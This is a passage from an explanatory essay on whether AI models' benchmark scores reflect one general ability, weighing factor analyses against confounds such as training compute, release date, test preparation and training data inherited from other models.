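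The reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Both were large versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, and they scored 3.1 and 3.6 on a scale where the average is 0. The next-best model scored 1.0.

The study's most direct challenge to a common ability concerns instruction tuning, which is further training to make a model follow instructions and answer questions. Tuned models tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) and lower language-modelling scores (−0.50). Burnell and colleagues conclude that a change which improves one ability might impair another. Their scores for individual models make this less clear. The data include GPT-3 and InstructGPT models in the same four sizes, and at no size were the tuned models both clearly better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. At the three smaller sizes, they were worse at language modelling and hardly differed in reasoning.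 At the largest size, they were far better at reasoning and slightly better at language modelling.

The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so a general factor could still sit above them, as g sits above the group factors in human tests. The choice of tests also affects which factors appear. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac included none. In both studies larger models tended to score higher on the factors, and Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is mostly a proxy for model scale.

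### One large factor and what it leaves over

The models in both studies are now several generations old, but the general factor still appears in more recent work. In a 2026 analysis of 156 models by Haznitrama and colleagues, one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *Parallel analysis*, which compares the factors with those found in random data of the same shape, did not support a second factor.

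Other researchers have found smaller dimensions alongside the large one. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a set of creativity tests, one factor explained 81.5% of the variance across six domains and 83 models. This factor remained after the researchers controlled for fluid reasoning, so the creativity tests seem to share something that the reasoning measure does not capture. It could be a second broad ability, or the part of a single ability that an imperfect reasoning measure misses.

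Krakauer removed the first component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative. Much of this is arithmetic, because a model that scores above its general level on some benchmarks must score below it on others. With five benchmarks of equal weight and equal leftover variance, the correlations would average −0.25, and his averaged −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school mathematics with writing code (0.53). These pairs look like the group factors that Spearman found in Latin and French.

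*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives every test-taker four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and an ability tied to older question-answering tests. The four-ability model predicted held-out scores much better than a one-ability model. Part of this improvement may come from including groups of humans, whose strengths are very different from those of AI models. Only 6% of the cells in the score table were filled, and repeated runs agreed on the four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that a new release in a model family is probably better than the one before.

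The number of factors therefore depends partly on the method and the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) extracted eight from 60 models. It is much easier to defend the claim that models differ mainly along one dimension, and in several smaller ways, than the mistaken claim that one number describes everything about a model.

### Epoch AI's analysis and "Claudiness"

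Epoch AI's principal component analysis examines one of these smaller differences more closely. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. If a model had been run with several reasoning settings, Epoch AI took its best score on each benchmark. Before running the analysis, Epoch AI filled each gap in the table of scores with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

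The first component, with about half the variance, had only positive weights. The largest ones were close together, from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single kind of test dominated it. The second component was only borderline significant when compared with random data. Its largest weights were these:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
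| OSUniverse | Operate a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physics from a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Claude models were relatively good at long tasks with tools and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

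The way Epoch AI filled the gaps could have strengthened this pattern. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, their scores fill its gaps and make the family look more uniform than it is. But a second method that needs no filled gaps found something similar. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model. They assume that

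score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, but fell short on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimised their models for different things. Much of their data overlaps with the data in Epoch AI's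 component analysis, so neither result independently confirms the other.

### The deep and the contingent world

Epoch AI uses these results to compare its two hypotheses. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, while in the "contingent" world, developers pay to improve separate abilities one by one. AI has fit both descriptions at different times. Early language models resembled the deep world, whereas AlphaGo resembled the contingent one because it played Go better than any human but could do nothing else.

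An ordinary table of benchmark scores is not enough to distinguish a common ability from differences in developers' resources. Suppose abilities are separate, but some developers have more money and staff than others and spread them evenly across subjects. A model's score in each subject is then its developer's resources plus some luck specific to that subject. If the variance of resources is three times the variance of luck, any two subjects will correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A common ability with a loading of 0.87 on every test gives the same correlation, because 0.87 squared is about 0.75.

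Scores on different subjects could correlate across models because of a common ability inside the model or because of the developer's budget. To tell which, researchers would need to know what happens when a developer works on only one subject. Every score would rise if the cause is a common ability, but only that subject's score would rise if the cause is the budget. Benchmark tables rarely show this, because developers usually work on many subjects at once.

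If the correlation is contingent, every gain on every benchmark costs money, and progress depends on whether developers can keep buying training data and compute. If the correlation is deep, work on one subject also improves others at no extra cost.

Epoch AI thinks that Claudiness is a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding and other long tasks with tools, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If a single ability determined performance on every task, such specialisation should not be possible.

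This counts against the strict form of the deep hypothesis, in which developers can raise only one ability. It counts only slightly against a weaker form, in which a common ability explains most of the differences between models' scores and developers can also add specialised skills. Spearman's own model includes a factor specific to each test, and later versions add group factors, which are shared by some tests but not all.

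Relative weakness is also not enough to show an absence of transfer. The second component describes what remains after the first accounts for a model's general level, so a negative weight for mathematics means that Claude models are worse at it than their general level would predict. Suppose there are only two tests, and training a model on coding raises its coding score by 10 points and its mathematics score by 4. The average gain is 7, so coding gains 3 points more than average and mathematics 3 points less. With no transfer, coding would gain 10 points and mathematics 0, and the differences from the average would be +5 and −5. Mathematics has a negative sign in both cases, even though the training improved it in the first.

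A model that processes images poorly could do badly on the vision tests, VPCT and VideoMME, however well it reasons. That would be a real weakness, but it would show little about whether reasoning is one ability or many.

Epoch AI sees stronger evidence for the contingent world in developers' heavy investment in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. This spending would be strange if general improvements were enough. But developers may buy such data because it improves their models more broadly, so the spending isn't conclusive either.

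### Tests for which models have not prepared

Epoch AI proposes a more direct test. Researchers would find a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then check whether scores on it correlate with the general dimension. They should if models have a common ability, but only weakly if each ability comes from its own targeted work, because nobody would have worked on that benchmark.

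It is hard to tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Developers keep most of their training data secret, so a task that seems strange to a researcher may be common in that data. Selection is also a problem, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention. Even a high correlation would be open to interpretation, since an unusual test can still require ordinary skills such as following instructions.

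Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* comes close to this proposal. The model has to find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game secret to make it harder for developers to prepare for the benchmark. In August 2026 it reported that AI systems had improved on these puzzles, although developers seem unlikely to have trained them on this game after pretraining. It also reported that on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which systems build large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in programming languages with little available training material as in others.

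These results are evidence that gains spread beyond the tasks developers work on, and they count against an extreme contingent view in which nothing transfers. They don't show how far the gains spread, because a puzzle game resembles other puzzle games and programming in a rare language resembles programming in a common one. Epoch AI itself says that generalisation is less clear further from the training data. On its benchmark EBR-bench, in which a system plays a long strategy board game repeatedly, systems play reasonably well from the start but have shown little if any improvement with practice. This matters for Ilić and Gignac's doubt about achievement, because learning from experience with something new is part of what many people mean by intelligence.

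Haznitrama and colleagues provide the correlation that Epoch AI asked for, though on less obscure tests. They adapted three psychological tests for AI models. In one, the model completes a pattern in a grid. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without wasting moves, and in the third, it works out a sorting rule that changes without warning. The tests are decades old and the models' training data surely included descriptions of them, but the researchers generated new text versions of the grid puzzles.

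The best models matched or exceeded a small group of human volunteers on the text versions. On the multiple-choice version of the grid puzzles, people averaged 43% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 54%. The models' results were much more uneven with images. Their scores on the box search ranged from 0 to a perfect 1, while people's scores clustered near the top.

Across the ten models, the average score on the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks. A common ability would produce such a correlation, and even with so few models the true value is probably above 0.5. But scores on the image version of the grid puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. Psychologists regard such puzzles as one of the best measures of fluid reasoning in people, so a common ability like the human one should have made this correlation higher. Poor vision may have hidden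 the effect, and with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The image puzzles did correlate at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, although only six models had scores on both.

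## Training compute and release date as the common cause

A model could do well on both familiar and unfamiliar tests simply because it is larger and newer than other models. If that is the main reason for the correlations, the general factor mostly reflects how much compute went into a model and when its developer released it.

Compute has an advantage over g as a candidate cause because researchers don't have to infer it from test scores. They can often find out or estimate how much compute a developer used, then calculate how large a correlation between abilities it would produce. They usually use the logarithm of compute, so that every tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

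Suppose two benchmarks each correlate at 0.9 with log compute and have nothing else in common. In Spearman's one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the general factor, g. If log compute takes the place of g, each loading is 0.9, and the benchmarks should correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Now suppose that they actually correlate at 0.90. The partial correlation between benchmarks x and y, with compute c removed, is

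r_xy·c = (r_xy − r_xc r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

The numerator subtracts the 0.81 correlation that compute alone would produce. Compute also predicts 81% of the variation in each benchmark, so the denominator rescales the difference by the remaining 19%. The answer is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. Models that beat the score predicted from their compute on one benchmark would still tend to do so on the other, so compute alone could not explain the correlation.

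Some abilities depend on scale more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size predicted 81% of the variation in models' internal knowledge of facts but only about 50% of the variation in their linguistic competence. These figures correspond to correlations with the logarithm of size of 0.9 and 0.7, so size alone would make the two abilities correlate at about 0.64.

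### Observational scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more compute. Researchers usually estimate them by training several models in the same way at different sizes, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used existing models instead. They ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

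They then compared the components with training compute, which they estimated as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Their central formula is

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

Here S is a model's standing on the components, C is its training compute, θ_f is how quickly models in family f improve with compute, and ν_f is the family's starting point. A second formula predicts the model's score on another task from S, using an S-shaped curve to keep the prediction between 0 and 1.

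Within model families, the first component rose almost linearly with log compute, which predicted more than 90% of its variation. That figure is weaker evidence of a linear relationship than it seems, because most families contain only a few models. If a family had three models equally spaced in log compute, and the score rose by one point and then by two, a straight line would still predict 96% of the variation.

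The result is still good evidence that extra compute raises many scores together. Models in the same family usually share a developer, a training method and much of their data, so few other differences could explain why the larger ones do better.

Compute predicts ability much less well across model families than within one. Ruan and colleagues fitted formulas to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Formulas based on the components were far more accurate than those based on compute, probably because some families get much more ability out of the same compute.

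A model's ordinary benchmark scores help predict its score on a new task even when its training compute is known. If compute were the only common cause and researchers measured it accurately, the other scores would not improve the prediction.

### Removing the effect of model size

Kearns tested the explanation on 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard. The tests were 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier language models had done worse than the average human rater. All were multiple choice. The leaderboard listed parameter counts, so Kearns used these as the measure of scale and fitted a curve to each subtask:

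score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the number of parameters, c is the score from guessing, β is the log size at which a model gets halfway from guessing to a perfect score, and α is how steeply scores rise around that point. Kearns subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue, which measures how much variation the largest factor captures, fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

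Most of the correlation between subtasks remained after controlling for model size, because size predicted only part of the variation in each. It predicted 52% in "Ruin names", in which the model picks the funniest change to a name, but only 12% in "Web of lies", in which it works out who is telling the truth. Even two subtasks at the top of this range would correlate at only about 0.52 if size were all they had in common, and the average pair correlated at 0.64. For a pair in the middle of the range, where size predicts 32% of the variation in each, the partial correlation formula reduces 0.64 to 0.47, very close to the average that Kearns found.

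Parameter count is a crude measure of compute, however. If two developers each train a 7-billion-parameter model, but one uses ten times as much text, that model takes ten times the compute despite having the same parameter count. Controlling for parameter count can therefore leave a large correlation between tests even when compute explains all of it. Suppose that compute is the only thing two tests have in common, that each test correlates with it at 0.9, and that parameter count correlates with it at 0.8. Controlling for parameter count would leave a correlation of 0.61 between the tests, while controlling for compute would leave none. The results therefore rule out parameter count, but not compute, as the whole explanation.

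### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's main aim was to build a better statistical model of the scores, the structured capabilities model. It starts from the ordinary factor model, x = Lf + e, and makes each capability depend on size:

f = w log n + ε

The weights w measure how much size raises each capability, and ε is the part of a model's capabilities that size doesn't predict. The capabilities in turn raise the scores, and e is the variation specific to individual subtasks. Because this setup assumes that size affects scores through capabilities, a good fit would not be evidence that it does.

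Kearns compared this structured model with an ordinary factor model, which ignores size, and with the principal components that Ruan and colleagues used. In the ordinary model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in the raw scores. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size.

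The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the structured model also used rescaled scores. The rescaling stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. When Kearns ran an ordinary factor analysis on the rescaled scores, without any information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling had split up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Size predicted 47% of the variation in the original dominant factor, which is a lot for one variable but too little for the factor to be simply a measure of parameter count.

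The measures of fit gave mixed results. With rescaled scores, the version without size reproduced the correlations slightly better. The structured model, which includes size, did better on AIC and BIC, two criteria that reward a model for making the data more probable and penalise it for extra parameters. It has only five more parameters, and the gain in probability easily outweighed the penalty. This confirms the undisputed point that size helps to predict scores.

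The prediction test is better evidence about the cause of the correlations. Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a formula to the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask and used it to predict the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
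| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model beat the principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 70% of its average advantage came from a single subtask. Both methods predicted an AI model's score on a subtask from its scores on the other 18, and both did far better than parameter count, which fits what Ruan and colleagues found with compute.

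Kearns's factors also suggest that size may improve several abilities at different rates. One factor rose early and was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects. Another appeared mainly in the largest models and was strongest on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. The analysis is observational, as Kearns says, so it can't establish that size caused either pattern.

### Removing the effect of release date

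Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish the models' size or training compute, but release dates are public, so researchers can use them as a rough substitute.

For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores of 19 models against their release dates. Scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and by 34 on competition mathematics. Release date predicted 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. He then repeated the analysis on the gaps between each model's scores and the trend lines.

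After Krakauer adjusted the scores on five benchmarks for release date, all ten correlations between them remained positive. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer reports that the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, but the 0.82 comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the five he adjusted, a first component with 90% of the variance and nearly equal weights implies an original average of about 0.87, so release date had a larger effect than his comparison suggests. The adjusted correlations ranged from 0.47, between school mathematics and graduate-level science, to 0.90, between school mathematics and writing code.

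As a second check, Krakauer analysed models released close together to reduce the effect of release date. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. He interprets the fall as a real decline in the general factor, caused by developers specialising. But the earlier period is twice as long as the later one. At 34 points a year, competition mathematics scores would have changed a lot in that time, so part of the 92% could still come from the time trend. Seven models is also a very small sample, and when Krakauer shuffled the scores at random, the first component still explained at least 58% of the variance in one run out of twenty.

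*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is a larger and more recent analysis that uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The main sample had 12 benchmarks and 96 rows. Each row was a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appeared more than once. Zhu wanted to know whether the four "economic" benchmarks, which imitated paid professional work or long tasks with tools, measured something different from the other eight.

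Zhu extracted three factors, the first of which accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date predicted about half of the variation in models' scores on this factor. After Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points, so the prediction failed.

Little depends on that narrow miss. The 95% interval for the fall ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no fall at all and with one twice as large as predicted. The threshold was also based on a misreading of Kearns's results, as Zhu acknowledges: Zhu had taken the drop from 72% to 41% as the effect of correcting for scale. Other versions of the analysis gave different answers:

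| Sample | Rows | Variables removed | Fall in first factor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 96 | Date | 14.9 points |
| One row per model | 89 | Date | 24.1 points |
| Models with known compute | 58 | Date | 16.5 points |
| Models with known compute | 58 | Date and compute | 9.3 points |

The last row is puzzling because removing both compute and date produced a smaller fall than removing date alone. Removing both variables takes out everything that either one predicts, no matter how the regression divides the predictive power between them. So Zhu's suggested explanation, that the two variables share the same predictive power because newer models are also larger, can't account for the smaller fall.

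The measure probably explains this. The share compares the first factor with the other two, so it can rise if the adjustment weakens the other two more than the first. It also doesn't show how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If a single factor produced all the correlations, its share would be 100% before and after adjusting for date, even if the adjustment made the correlations much weaker. A fall from 74.5% to 59.6% therefore doesn't mean that date accounts for 14.9% of the general factor, or for any other specific part of it.

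Parallel analysis supported only one factor both before and after Zhu removed the date trend. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

Zhu also predicted models' scores on each economic benchmark. Release timing and model scale predicted 46% of the variation, the average score on the other 11 benchmarks predicted 77%, and three factors extracted from those benchmarks predicted 81%. The three factors' small advantage over the average disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees. The much larger gap between 46% and 77% shows, as in Kearns's study, that models' other scores contain a good deal of information that their scale and release timing do not.

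### When compute works through an ability

Training compute may produce a common ability, in which case adjusting for compute also removes much of the variation in that ability. All these adjustments instead treat compute or release date as competing with a common ability to explain the correlations.

The two benchmarks that correlated at 0.9 with compute and at 0.90 with each other fit two different accounts of what compute does:

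- **Compute raises a common ability.** The ability correlates at 0.95 with compute and at 0.95 with each benchmark. Each benchmark then correlates with compute at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90, and the benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90.
- **Compute raises two separate skills.** Each skill correlates with compute at 0.9, which produces a correlation of 0.81 between the benchmarks. Something else, such as some developers having better data in both subjects, brings it up to 0.90.

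Both accounts give a partial correlation of 0.47, but only the first includes a common ability. In that account, the common ability produces the whole correlation of 0.90, including the part that disappears when researchers control for compute. The remaining 0.47 comes from differences in ability between models with the same compute.

A large fall in the correlations between abilities after adjusting for training compute or release date is not evidence against a common ability. The remaining correlations don't measure that ability either, since they could also come from shared training data, answer formats or errors in the estimated compute.

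If abilities still correlate strongly after researchers adjust for an accurate measure of compute, compute cannot be the only common cause. Studies so far have adjusted for parameter count or release date instead for most of their models, so they provide weaker evidence that compute is not the only one.

Release date is harder to interpret than compute, because it stands for everything that has changed over time. Newer models have had better training data and methods as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues tried to separate these influences by assuming that a model's capability is

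C = k log F + b

where F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in each family share the same methods. On their scale, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about 1.05.

The best models gained about 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year with no increase in compute, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no fall to a fiftyfold fall, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values for k. But if it is roughly right, removing the date trend also removes a large amount of progress that didn't come from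 compute.

### Models that would separate the two accounts

Compute and training methods have improved together, so the most informative models are those that don't follow the trend. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that among the most efficient of these models, training compute fell about fiftyfold while scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, barely changed, from 16.6% to 18.0%. Industry-wide progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the improvement in efficiency. But among the top-scoring models, higher scores came mainly from scaling.

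Researchers could test whether compute acts only through a common ability by comparing an older model with a newer one that does equally well on reasoning benchmarks but was trained with far less compute. If it does, the two models should be about equal on most other benchmarks too. If compute also builds particular skills directly, the older model should be better at those. Factual knowledge is an obvious skill to check, since *Towards Fundamental Language Models* found that it rose about twice as fast with model size as linguistic competence did.

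The sample that Ruan and colleagues collected included StarCoder and CodeLlama, which were trained specifically on code. The second and third components, which gave most weight to mathematics and programming, accounted for about 17% of the variation among all the models. Models can evidently differ in their relative strengths as well as in their overall level, but the first component still accounted for much more of the variation.

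An experiment would give clearer answers. Researchers could train many small models of the same size on the same amount of text, and randomly vary how much of it was mathematics, code or history. Compute would be the same for every model, so it couldn't cause any correlation between their scores. If each skill depended only on text about its own subject, scores in different subjects would tend to correlate negatively, because more mathematics would leave less room for history. If some kinds of text improved a common ability, models trained on more of it would do better in every subject, and the scores could correlate positively despite the trade-off.

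Comparing existing models is cheaper, but it requires accurate compute figures. Those figures can be misleading for distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs and so benefit from compute that their own total doesn't include. Ho and colleagues therefore left such models out of their estimates of progress.

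## Shared training data and training for the tests

Developers with the same amount of compute can produce very different models by choosing different training data. Explanations of why benchmark scores correlate often run together three claims about that data:

- Models learn from much the same text.
- Some models have more or better data than others in nearly every subject.
- Developers add training material that resembles the benchmarks.

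A simple formula shows what each of these could do to the correlations:

score on test i = s + q + p_i + e_i

Here s is what every model gains from the text they all share, q is the quality of a model's other data across all subjects, p_i is its preparation for test i, and e_i is everything else that affects its score on that test. Because s is the same for every model, it cannot make the scores correlate, and it drops out of the calculation. If q, p and e are unrelated to one another and have the same variances on both tests, the correlation between the tests is

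r = (Var(q) + Cov(p_1, p_2)) / (Var(q) + Var(p) + Var(e))

Better data in every subject can produce a correlation, because Var(q) is in the numerator. The effect of preparation depends on how developers spread it over the tests. Suppose that q has a variance of 60 and e a variance of 20, and that preparation has a variance of 20 whenever developers differ in it:

| How developers prepare their models | Correlation |
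|---|---|
| All prepare to the same degree | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Some prepare more than others, equally for both tests | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Preparation for one test is unrelated to preparation for the other | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| More preparation for one test means less for the other | 40/100 = 0.40 |

The table also suggests an experiment in which researchers give every model the same preparation, which moves all the cases to the first row. A fall in the correlations would mean that preparation had been raising them, and a rise would mean that it had been lowering them.

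Data quality across all subjects is harder to study because developers rarely publish their data. Ruan and colleagues found that some model families get more ability than others from the same compute. Better data could explain this difference, but so could better training methods.

### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. This differs from training on the test questions themselves, which researchers regard as cheating. For example, some developers add instructions and worked answers to their pretraining data, or rewrite part of that data as questions and answers. Others try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark results.

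Technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023, so the researchers compared models from before and after November of that year. They tested 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare the two groups at equal compute, they fitted

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the log of the compute at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal compute.

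Newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and the lead disappeared on both benchmarks.

They also tested the models on five harder benchmarks, without adapting the fine-tuning data to them:

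| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Lead after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | Not significant |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | Not significant |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | Not significant |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps) | 1.5 | Not significant |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2.5 | 1.5, not significant |
| MATH, level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

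The adjustment worked least well where the fine-tuning material matched the test poorly. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

The study also reproduced the newer models' lead artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models. This raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Another round of fine-tuning, applied to both the copies and the originals, removed the difference again.

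The clearest evidence comes from changing only the form of the questions. On ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (common sense), researchers usually calculate the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model doesn't see a list of options. In this "cloze" format, newer models had no significant lead. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, newer models led by about 7 points in the usual multiple-choice format, but this lead vanished in the cloze format.

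The newer models' advantage was in answering multiple-choice questions. If they had simply memorised the test questions or known more science, they should have led in both formats.

### What preparation does to the correlations

Newer models led on all seven benchmarks, so mixing them with older models in one table will produce stronger correlations than compute alone would. Some of the time trend that Krakauer and Zhu removed from their data may therefore come from preparation for tests. But the preparation was also uneven. The newer models' lead ranged from 10% of the gap between the best and worst models on BIG-Bench Hard to 25% on GSM8K. Giving all models the same fine-tuning moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and moved one model by 16.

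In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured the net effect on agreement between benchmarks. They took 61 models from six families, none with more than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training examples. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and compared the rankings before and after.

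The study measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% when the analysis included only Alibaba's Qwen models.

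The positive correlations among these models' test scores became stronger when the researchers evened out the models' preparation. By the reasoning in the first table, that preparation had on balance been lowering the correlations, so training for the tests can't be the main reason the scores correlate.

Some of the rise in agreement between benchmarks may come from fine-tuning raising small models' scores above chance. Without preparation, these models often score no better than chance, and the differences between their scores are mostly noise. After fine-tuning, their ranking starts to reflect real differences between the models. This would increase agreement between benchmarks even if no developer had favoured one test over another.

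Fine-tuning might also have created the agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well the models predicted text from 2025, which none of them could have seen in pretraining. Among base models, the ranking on this measure before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, so the differences that fine-tuning brought out were evidently there beforehand.

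Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single underlying factor dominates how well models can perform once they are prepared for the tests. Models' scores on this factor rise with pretraining compute, and the sample runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the factor may be scale. It is still unclear whether compute raises scores by improving one ability or many.

The leading commercial models might behave differently. Zhang and colleagues could not include them because their developers don't easily allow this kind of fine-tuning. A large developer has the resources to prepare for every popular benchmark at once, as in the second row of the first table. Preparation could raise the correlations in a sample that mixes models from such developers with models from less thorough ones.

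### Data inherited from other models and from benchmarks

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of 15 model families through technical reports and research papers. Its hand-built record covers 1,161 datasets, models, websites and other sources, with 2,778 links between them. A link might mean that one model generated or filtered another's training data, or graded the other model's answers.

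In every family except Mistral 7B, some of the links to other models led to closed ones, whose weights are not public. OpenAI was the most common source overall, and some of its competitors relied on it. The chains can be so long that developers lose track of them. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence, but one of OLMo 3's datasets included questions, taken from another dataset, that Llama 3.1 had rewritten. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements that Claude 3 had made up, because Claude 3's outputs had ended up in its training data.

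Benchmark material also spreads through shared training data. OLMo 3's training data included prompts from AGIEval, one of the benchmarks its developers used to evaluate it. Questions and answers from TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level problems, appeared in both the training and the evaluation of the OLMo 3, Nemotron 3 and SmolLM3 families.

What inheritance does to the correlations depends on how unevenly models inherit. If every developer used the same amount of text from the same strong model, the effect would belong to s in the formula and would drop out. If some developers used more of it, or had access to a better source, their models could gain in every subject that the text covered, which would raise the correlations through q. Material from one benchmark would act through p_i. Hong and colleagues establish that the links exist, but they did not measure how much text passed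 along each one or what it did to the scores. Many links are also missing, especially for closed models, whose developers disclose little. (Inheritance also makes models less independent of one another, a problem for anyone who treats them as a sample.)

### Models that make the same mistakes

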